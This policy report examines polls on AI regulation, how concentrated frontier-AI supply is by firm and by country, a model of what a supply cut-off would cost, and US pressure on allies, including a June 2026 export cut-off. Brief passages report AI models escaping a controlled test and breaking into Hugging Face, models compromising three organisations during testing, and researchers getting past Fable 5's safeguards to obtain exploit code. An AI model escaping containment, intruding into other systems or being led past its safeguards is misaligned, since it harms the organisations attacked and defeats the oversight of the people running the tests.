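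Small changes in a poll question can have large effects on the answers. People can think a disaster is possible without putting it near the top of their worries. In the Public First poll, 62.3% of the French saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But when YouGov asked people in nine countries in mid-2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 13% on average chose AI or robots, slightly fewer than chose the death of the bees, as English and colleagues report. In Britain, 19% of the 2,000 adults Censuswide surveyed in autumn 2026 considered AI a "threat to humanity", according to TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*.

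The same Censuswide survey asked who should be responsible if a personal AI agent (a system that acts on its user's behalf) broke the law. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that 40% named the company that built it and 18% the person using it. The public seems to share business users' preference for placing duties on the companies that build AI. Eskenzi PR, a public-relations agency for cybersecurity companies, gathered the data, and its clients may benefit from worry about rogue agents.

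Polls commissioned by campaigners also need to be interpreted with care. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI on 16–17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models, 71% supported licensing and 60% supported a ban on AI that could become smarter than people. The organisation's summary contrasts the "current unregulated approach" with a framework to prevent dangers. If the questions used similar language, they probably raised support for regulation. Still, the lower support for a ban suggests that respondents distinguished between the measures.

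Later that year, City AM reported that 96% of Britons wanted audits of powerful systems, 90% wanted approval before frontier models were trained and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. These figures are well above ControlAI's results for testing and licensing. City AM credited YouGov but did not give the question wording, sponsor, sample size or dates. Without the original tables, the figures are too weak to support a claim of near-unanimity.

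Other surveys suggest the public is less alarmed. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A nine-country survey by Mandate found that 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, adds that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France and three other countries were neutral or unsure about AI's merits.

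People can like AI and still want rules for it. Spain was the most positive country in English and colleagues' study, yet 73% of Spaniards preferred regulation to free development. The large undecided group may matter more to a government, because news or a well-run campaign could sway it in either direction.

Many voters worry about their jobs as well as catastrophe. Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (July 2026) found that one in three British adults, and nearly half of those under 50, thought AI could put their job at risk. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes an 11-country survey from spring 2024 that presented people with different effects of workplace AI. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI eliminated jobs without increasing firms' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. A government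 could therefore address some of the public's concern through retraining or labour law, neither of which would affect a foreign model developer.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change the balance?

Political scientists often argue that business wins when an issue is obscure and loses when voters notice it. A company facing an expensive rule will pay people to read every draft, while a voter who might gain a little from the rule has no reason to follow it that closely. Once the issue is in the news, ministers have to think about votes, and private access to them becomes less valuable.

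In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations, apparently after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet. Mondaq (2026) describes both incidents and the response in the British Parliament.

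The British government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, and the public favoured regulation, but in spring 2026 Computer Weekly could find no bill or consultation. Before July, business seemed to have quietly got its way. The lack of rules suited developers, but this does not prove that they caused it. The government may have held back because it feared losing access to American models or had more urgent bills to pass.

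After July, AI received more attention in Parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence in September, and members of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. The government rejected the shutdown powers. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office argued that blocking access would not stop others from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. The same argument would apply to almost any British rule restricting access to a model built abroad.

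The polls do not show a clear rise in support for regulation, because their questions differ too much to show a trend and support was already so high that it had little room to grow. YouGov found 78% in favour in late 2025. In Opinium's survey of the British public on 16–29 April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In September, an Opinium poll for the radio station LBC found that 69% wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less.

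Attitudes to more drastic measures are just as hard to compare. In LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, 37% wanted a pause on the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether, for a total of 55%. But in ControlAI's poll of January 2025, 73% had already favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence. These figures don't show whether the incidents made Britons more or less supportive of restrictions.

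The incidents may instead have made people care more about a view they already held. Almost one in four Britons told Opinium that recent warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. But in December 2025, YouGov had already found that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media (2026) published that result on 22 June, before the incidents became public.

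The two September polls also cannot show how the July incidents alone affected public opinion, because warnings from inside the AI industry came between the incidents and the polls. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over the dangers of AI, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. Opinium credited warnings from industry insiders for the change in public mood.

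Business was no longer united either. Clubic reports that more than 1,200 employees of American AI laboratories had called for coordination and a slowdown in late July, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later backed Amodei's appeal. Some of the largest foreign developers had thus asked for restraint, while Mistral, a domestic developer, opposed it, so a strict European rule adopted after September would not simply be a victory of voters over business.

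By the end of November, the increase in attention had led to speeches, declarations and draft bills, but no new binding law on frontier AI in Britain. Four months is a short time to pass such a law.

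## How concentrated the supply of frontier AI is and what dependence costs

Companies that build on foreign AI models may accept weaker rules on developers if they fear losing access. How much they could lose depends on who else could supply them and how much worse the next-best model is. American and Chinese firms dominate most of the supply chain, but some of the figures used to show this are less reliable than they seem.

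### The origin of the 90% figure

*Capability club*, an early 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. It also reports that they released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world.

The 90% figure probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15% in March 2025. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, gives almost the same shares for data up to July 2025, with 74% for the United States, 14% for China and 4.8% for the EU. But Haag notes that the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity.

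The split in computing capacity between the United States and China is especially uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* shows China's share reaching about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falling, but the researchers could not tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data. Haag warns that China hides much of its capacity and that smuggled chips may lead analysts to underestimate it.

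Comparing totals also shows how much is missing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) measures computing power in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. For October 2025 it gives 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. These add up to about 1.4 million, while United Nations University reports a world total of 17.1 million.

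ECFR's count of 73 models is harder to trace. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2024, a total of 55. Later additions to the underlying list may explain part of the difference, since counts for 2025 also vary. The Next Web (2026) reports 50 American and 30 Chinese models for that year, while the South Korean government figures that Brookings cites are 59 and 35, with eight for South Korea.

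Any such count also gives a modest model the same weight as a leading one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks models and chips, attributes 45 large-scale models to the EU and 42 to Britain. But when Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, weights Epoch's notable models by the computing power used to train them, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

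### From chips to models

Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips is better than researchers' data on where the chips are. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* covers chip manufacturing and data centres. The table combines these with the other sources.

| Layer | Concentration | Source |
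|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia supplies over 60% of AI computing power | United Nations University |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip | Stanford HAI |
| Data centres | The United States has 5,427, more than ten times any other country | Stanford HAI |
| Ownership of computing power | Five American companies held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 | Epoch AI |
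| Cloud capacity | With the United States at 100, China is at 35, Britain 18, Germany 16 and France 7 | Haag |
| Model training | The United States and China account for nearly all the compute behind notable models | Poleg |

TSMC is the main exception to American and Chinese control of the supply chain. Another is ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making machines. Elsewhere in the chain, the gap may still be growing. According to Haag, the United States added 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, compared with 1.6 in the EU and 0.2 in Britain. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing sites, which Brookings expects to receive up to €10 billion in public money. The five American companies may spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

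A customer can depend on several of these layers at once. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A French bank that replaces one American model with another may therefore still depend on the same cloud provider.

### Why counting firms misleads

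The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. It is close to 0 for a market with many tiny firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. If four developers have 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% of the market, the index is

35² + 30² + 20² + 15² = 2,750.

That is fairly concentrated, but a customer who dislikes one developer's prices still has three others to try. If the first three are American, though, a single order from Washington could stop all of them. For a foreign government worried about an export ban, they amount to one supplier with 85% of the market, and the index by jurisdiction is

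85² + 15² = 7,450.

Concentration is also much higher in real data when firms are grouped by country. Google has about 25% of the world's AI computing power, and the other four large American owners together have about 46%. If those four had equal shares and everyone else were tiny, the concentration index by firm would be around 1,150. With the five counted as a single American bloc, it would be at least 71², or 5,041.

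The two indexes are useful for different risks. Competition between American firms protects a foreign customer against one firm's price rise or bankruptcy, but not against a US government order to all of them. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues that a government with jurisdiction over a model's owner can also control the model, even when it runs on servers in another country. An American company's data centre outside Paris therefore does little to lower the index by jurisdiction. This argument is too strong for open-weight models, because a government can forbid new releases but cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

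Grouping suppliers by country returns the index to its original use. The economist Albert Hirschman devised a version of it in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only about 1% of Germany's, so a break in trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

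### The loss from a cut-off

Concentration shows who could cut off a country but not how much damage it would do. Let *V* be the yearly value a country gets from frontier models. Let *g* be the frontier premium, here the share of that value that the best available substitute cannot provide, and let *C* be the cost of switching. After a cut-off, the country gets (1 − *g*)*V* from the substitute and pays *C*, so its loss in the first year is

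V − [(1 − g)V − C] = gV + C.

With *V* = 100 and *C* = 5, the loss is 15 if *g* is 0.1 and 45 if *g* is 0.4, so the threat triples even though supply is equally concentrated in both cases.

This can decide whether a government keeps a strict rule. In the earlier model of stringency, a government that wanted a rule of 5 would retreat to 3 if the expected loss from a complete cut-off was more than 4. Suppose both models use the same units and the stricter rule makes a cut-off 10 percentage points more likely. At the lower premium, the expected loss is then 1.5, so the government keeps its rule of 5. At the higher premium, the loss is 4.5, so it retreats to 3.

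Switching makes less sense if the cut-off will be short. A country that waits loses all of *V* during the cut-off but avoids *C*. With these numbers, it loses less by waiting if the cut-off lasts under about 20 days when *g* is 0.1, or under about 30 days when *g* is 0.4. The American restrictions of June 2026 ended on 1 July, according to *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down* in The Indian Express, so a customer who had known how short they would be might reasonably have waited.

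A country that avoids frontier models altogether usually gives up more than it can expect to lose from a cut-off. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between "dependency" on foreign systems and the "weakness" of going without them. A country that uses only the substitute loses *gV* every year, while one that uses frontier models and can switch loses *gV* + *C* only in a year when it is cut off. If *g* is 0.1, avoiding frontier models is better only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 10/15, or about 67%. Keeping data and software portable is a more attractive precaution because it lowers *C* without giving up the better model. The calculation leaves out other harms that worry Abecassis and colleagues, such as data theft and worse terms of trade.

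Hirschman similarly thought that a country's influence over a trading partner depended on how much the partner gained from the trade, how hard it would be to adjust to losing it, and which domestic groups had an interest in keeping it. The first two correspond roughly to *gV* and *C*, and the third covers business users of AI such as banks and manufacturers.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, 2024) develops this idea formally. In its model, a dominant country can demand concessions up to the point where the target would rather lose the relationship, and its power grows disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. In a standard formula for this kind of model, the target's loss from ending the relationship is proportional to −ln(1 − *s*), where *s* is the dominant country's share. That value is about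 4.6 at a share of 99% and 2.3 at 90%, so alternative suppliers can halve the loss by raising their combined share from 1% to 10%.

That is encouraging for middle powers, but Clayton and his co-authors also find that although each country may gain from making itself less dependent, if they all do it separately they can break up trade more than any of them would want.

### How large is the frontier premium?

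Benchmarks are a poor direct measure of *g*. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the top American model only 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival in March 2026, before the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A model that scores 2.7% lower could be worth almost as much to a translator but much less to a company trying to find security flaws before others do.

Another clue is how long open-weight models take to catch up, which Epoch AI estimated at about four months in May 2026. Abecassis and colleagues mention a lag of three months for some capabilities but more than six months in their overall comparison, so the estimate depends on which capabilities and models researchers compare.

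A lag in months can be turned into a rough value for *g*. Suppose the value of the best models doubles every *D* months, and the substitute is as useful as the best model was *L* months ago. Then

g = 1 − 2^(−L/D).

The table uses this formula, with invented doubling times.

| Lag behind the frontier | Value doubles every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
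| 4 months | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 6 months | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

With Epoch's four-month lag, the first-year loss from a cut-off is about 16 if value doubles every two years and 42 if it doubles every six months. Economic value may well grow more slowly than test scores, because companies take time to reorganise their work around a new model. The lower end of the range is therefore more plausible for the economy as a whole, though not for every sector.

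Writers disagree about how much small differences in model quality matter. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most uses in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht counters this kind of argument by saying that AI will make competition fiercer, so a company with a slightly worse model could lose its customers to a rival with a better one. His example is high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to save microseconds.

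Both can be right about different users. A hospital that summarises notes with a slightly worse model still gets most of the benefit, but a trading firm or a cyber defender may get very little, because its result depends on beating an opponent. The premium is also higher for these users if a cut-off affects their own country but not their rivals.

Late access can leave foreign users behind even if they are never cut off. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. If the models' value doubles every year and each new one arrives two months late, foreign users are permanently about 11% behind. Being better able to switch suppliers would not prevent this loss, because they would still be buying from the same one.

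### What could replace an American model

For many users, Chinese open-weight models are the strongest substitutes. Brookings describes some of them as near-frontier and available at very low marginal cost. A company can run one on its own servers, where the developer cannot cut off the company's access or see its data.

But running a model at home does not remove every security risk. A developer could have trained it to write insecure code or give slanted answers in rare situations, and testers cannot try every input. According to the Atlantic Council, Chinese developers also have to register their models with the state before public release, which gives Beijing a chance to influence them. A company that uses a Chinese developer's online service instead also sends its data to a firm under Chinese jurisdiction.

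These objections matter most where a model controls something important. Brookings expects that regulators, security services and insurers may refuse to let a Chinese model control a power grid, port, hospital or telecommunications network, however low its price. It still accepts middle powers using Chinese open-weight models where they can adapt them securely and cheaply. There is much less reason to ban the use of a Chinese model for drafting advertisements.

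Mistral is the obvious European alternative where a Chinese model is unacceptable. It trains its own models, hosts other developers' models and is expanding its computing capacity in Europe. It could therefore replace some foreign cloud services as well as the model, but it would still depend on Nvidia hardware. If a power company's premium were 0.2 with a Chinese model and 0.4 with a European one (invented figures), a ban on Chinese models would raise its loss from 25 to 45.

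Developers may also stop releasing good open-weight models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of models that could help people build weapons or carry out attacks. Models already released would still work, but they would fall further behind the frontier each month. If the value of frontier models doubled every year, an open-weight model that was four months behind when releases stopped would be worth 21% less than a frontier model at first and 60% less a year later.

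### Carnegie's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium: "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World".

In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly because more computing power brings dramatic gains. The leading laboratories stay far ahead by stopping competitors from training cheaper models on their outputs. American export controls help preserve a lead in chips, so the gap with China also grows. The United States then has both a reason to restrict the best systems and the ability to do so.

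The loss formula gives a rough idea of what dependence would mean for each combination of speed and gap.

| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | A cut-off does little harm, and countries gain most by using cheap models widely | A cut-off hurts, but countries have time to develop a substitute |
| **Fast progress** | Substitutes keep up, but every country has to adapt quickly | A cut-off does severe harm, and the harm grows if substitutes stop improving |

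Winter-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge that the speed of progress is connected to the gap between the frontier and its substitutes, and the lag formula suggests the connection is strong. If value doubled every six months, substitutes would have to stay within about one month of the frontier to keep the premium at 0.1. A government that expects very fast progress therefore needs a good reason to believe open models will follow almost immediately.

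### The dispute over *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, assumes that the premium becomes very large. By 2027 in the scenario, France and Germany have proposed requiring European AI for critical public services. That year, a powerful open model sets off a wave of ransomware, and organisations that switched early to European AI have weak defences. The United States and China then ban open frontier models. By 2029 Washington is rationing frontier AI by country, and American cloud companies give most of Europe half its previous allocation.

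The scenario proposes that Europe build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity with American companies, under European jurisdiction and in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Kaltheuner, a critic of the scenario, points out that the proposal would put 15% of the world's AI computing power in Europe by 2031. Europe has about 5% now. Even if the world total doubled each year, well below its recent growth of 3.3 times a year, Europe would need about 96 times its current capacity to reach that share after five years.

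Caffarra accepts that Europe needs more computing power but disputes that American cloud companies have to build it, or that frontier access is worth having on almost any terms. She points to the open-weight alternatives and argues that contracts rarely hold over the long term and that profits go to the side with better outside options.

Deep integration could weaken a factory's position even as it makes the model more useful. Suppose it raises the value of frontier access (*V*) from 100 to 120 and the switching cost (*C*) from 5 to 40, with *g* at 0.1. If the supplier later raises its price until the factory is barely willing to stay, the factory keeps (1 − *g*)*V* − *C*, which is 85 before integration and 68 after it.

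A guarantee of access would help in this example only if it also limited the price and survived a change of policy in Washington. European jurisdiction over the data centres would help a little more, because a court could order an operator to keep the servers running, but the court could not easily make an American developer supply its next model despite an export ban.

*Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* argues that an American export ban would do much less damage than the Europe 2031 scenario suggests if advances keep leaking into replicas, as they seem to with Chinese models. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Kaltheuner objects that the scenario dramatises the danger of ignoring a real threat but leaves out the cost of preparing for one that never arrives.

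That cost depends on which preparations Europe makes. Portable software and computing capacity that can run any developer's models would be useful whether the premium is high or low. A long contract tied to one American supplier is riskier. It could be worthwhile if open-weight releases stop and the contract holds, but if substitutes stay four months behind, Europe could end up paying for access it barely needs.

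## How the United States, China and the developers put pressure on other governments' rules

In June 2026 a US export-control order took two of the world's leading models away from every customer, including customers in allied countries.

The risk of another cut-off gives a government a reason to weaken its AI rules only if stricter rules make a cut-off more likely. Foreign pressure can come through four channels, and its connection to AI rules depends on the channel.

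| Channel | Who acts | What they can withhold or impose | What they usually want | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld access | Mainly the US Commerce Department | Models, chips and cloud services | Security promises from developers | Yes, but its link to foreign AI rules is weak |
| Trade measures | The US president and trade officials; China's commerce ministry | Tariffs, visa bans, limits on minerals and parts | Repeal of a tax, lighter enforcement or reversal of a decision | Yes, both governments have used them |
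| Security ties | The US government | Early access for testers, intelligence, defence commitments | Rarely stated in public | More so for small withdrawals than for leaving an alliance |
| Delayed products | Developers | New models and features | Clearer or lighter rules | Yes for delays, much less for leaving a large market |

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave this kind of pressure its usual name in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They observe that traffic in global networks tends to collect at a few hubs. A bank, for example, gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, the "chokepoint effect".

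Their examples include SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, after American pressure and an EU regulation, SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

A state cannot use its authority over a hub without laws or agencies for doing so. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could monitor internet traffic through American companies but had much weaker legal powers to order those companies to shut foreigners out. Export-control law provides such powers for frontier AI. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before giving foreigners access to a controlled technology, even foreigners living in the United States.

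Being cut off from frontier AI does less damage than being cut off from SWIFT, and users can more easily switch for good. A bank cannot replace SWIFT unless other banks move too, but a hospital can change its AI model on its own. The supply of frontier AI is concentrated largely because training is so expensive, rather than because users need to share a system. The theory is also more useful for identifying who can apply pressure than for predicting what they will ask for.

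### The cut-off of June 2026

The United States had already tried to limit access to AI by country. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies buy advanced chips freely but capped sales to most other countries. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18. The rule also covered the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, just before companies had to comply with most of it.

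The 2026 order was much narrower and more abrupt. Three company statements, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), establish the dates:

- 2 June: Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.
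- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners.
- 12 June: At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic receives a directive barring foreign nationals from both new models. It disables them for everyone.
- 26 June: The US government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations.
- 30 June: The government lifts the export controls.
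- 1 July: Anthropic restores access.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors say the 2 June expansion covered governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists France, Germany, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and India among them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access.

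These partners appear to have kept the access they had just gained, because the directive named Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview, and Anthropic stated that access to all its other models would continue. Most customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. In the earlier loss formula, their frontier premium during the cut-off was therefore only the gap between two American models.

The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for Americans as well. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models and threatened financial and civil penalties.

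The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. It advised companies to work out which foreign nationals could use the model, including through software that calls it automatically. Such checks would make it easier for Washington to order another cut-off, because a developer that can identify its foreign users can disconnect them without disconnecting Americans.

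### Why Washington acted

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that this raised White House fears about Chinese access. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

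Anthropic disputed the danger. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it was correct, the order did little to keep China from having this ability.

Neither side's account mentions the AI Act or any other foreign regulation. Washington did not tell allied governments to change a law in return for access, so they had no concession to make.

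### Brussels, Paris and London protest

The next day, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the suspension showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty and the importance of its existing laws on AI and cybersecurity, according to El Periódico's *La Comisión Europea reivindica la "soberanía tecnológica"* (2026). On 14 June the Commission added that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026).

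Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 15 June that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, had its own reasons to publicise a quarrel between Europe and the United States, but its report is consistent with the Commission's other statements.

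In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, described the suspension as the arrival of the long-feared "kill switch". Macron was about to host a G7 summit at Evian, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the guests. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he planned to push for European access and led talks on deploying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". He called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle.

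Von der Leyen made a similar case for access at the summit. She argued that Europeans and Americans already relied on each other's technology and had connected financial systems, so both sides would benefit if European companies could use the best models safely (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

Keir Starmer, then UK prime minister, had officials lobby the White House for an exemption over the weekend after the order, Stan reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). But the article cites The Telegraph, which quoted a single anonymous source close to Trump as saying there was "zero chance".

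Britain's experience suggests that cooperation with Washington does not guarantee access. Britain lost access along with countries that regulate much more strictly, even though it had no frontier AI law for American developers to object to and its AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

### The limits on GPT-5.6 and the end of the ban

In late June OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners, around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company limited the release at the US government's request, after showing officials what the model could do.

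Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the government barred OpenAI from a public release. OpenAI called it a "request", which legally a company can refuse. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that declined to pause. It complied but objected that this sort of government control over access should not become "the long-term default", according to Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*.

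The government later removed both sets of restrictions, and got commitments from Anthropic in return. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which of its wider group of domestic and international partners would get Mythos 5. Washington therefore still had a say in which foreigners could use the model after the licence requirement ended.

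### Did governments change their rules afterwards?

None of the June statements from Brussels, Paris or London offered to weaken a rule. The EU kept its duties on frontier model developers, and Regnier treated the cut-off as a reason to value them. Britain still had no frontier AI law. By the end of November, Merz, von der Leyen and Macron had each supported at least one new international text on AI safety, so their public positions either stayed the same or became more demanding.

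The AI Act's revision may be an exception. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI. But the Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, seven months before the directive. The postponed duties also apply to particular uses, such as recruitment, and are separate from the duties for frontier developers.

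The cut-off can't be credited with the autumn declarations either, because other events could have changed a government's position. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Amodei called for slower development in September, and Burnham replaced Starmer in between. Even the EU's push for technological independence began before the cut-off, since the Commission presented its package on cloud services and chips in early June.

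The comparison is also a weak test of whether coercion works, because Washington did not ask for weaker rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government had estimated the yearly chance of a cut-off at 5% with weak rules and 7% with strict ones. After June it might raise those estimates to 15% and 17%. The total risk would have more than doubled, but strict rules would still add only two percentage points. The government would have a much stronger reason to find other suppliers, but only about as much reason as before to soften its law.

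If the government instead tripled both estimates, to 15% and 21%, strict rules would add six points, and softening them would look more attractive. The facts of the June case fit the first revision better, but tripling both estimates would be reasonable if the government had other evidence that Washington punishes strict rules.

### American pressure on regulation itself

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He complained that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept that". He did not attach a specific penalty to the warning. Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, but gave reasons other than American pressure.

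The US mission to the EU was more specific that April, when it put direct pressure on a frontier rule by writing to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the code in July anyway. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

Trade threats have focused on digital taxes and two EU laws on online platforms: the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on large platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and to review both laws.

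Canada was the first to give way. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3% tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would drop the tax. About three-quarters of its goods exports went to the United States, so it could not easily hold out. The threat was credible, the demand was clear, and Canada knew that it could restart the talks by giving up one tax.

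The EU has conceded less. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, it promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It did not agree to repeal either platform law. A few days later, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to restrict their access to exports of American technology and chips. That threat linked a country's digital rules to its supply of computing power, which the June 2026 directive did not do.

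In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US trade representative's office then named European companies, including Siemens, SAP and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the American market if the EU kept taking action against American ones. Putnam's advice to target groups that could change sides helps explain the choice. Mistral already opposed strict AI rules, but Siemens and SAP have far more American sales to lose than Mistral does and could press their government to compromise.

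A week after that threat, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as a European commissioner. The others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Although the accusation concerned online speech, an official drafting AI rules could still take the ban as a warning that they might be barred too. The threat of further bans is credible because imposing them does Washington very little harm.

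Washington suspended work on a technology partnership with London in December 2025, reportedly because of disagreements over Britain's own digital tax, food standards and other trade issues. As in the June cut-off, a light approach to AI regulation did not protect Britain from a dispute about something else.

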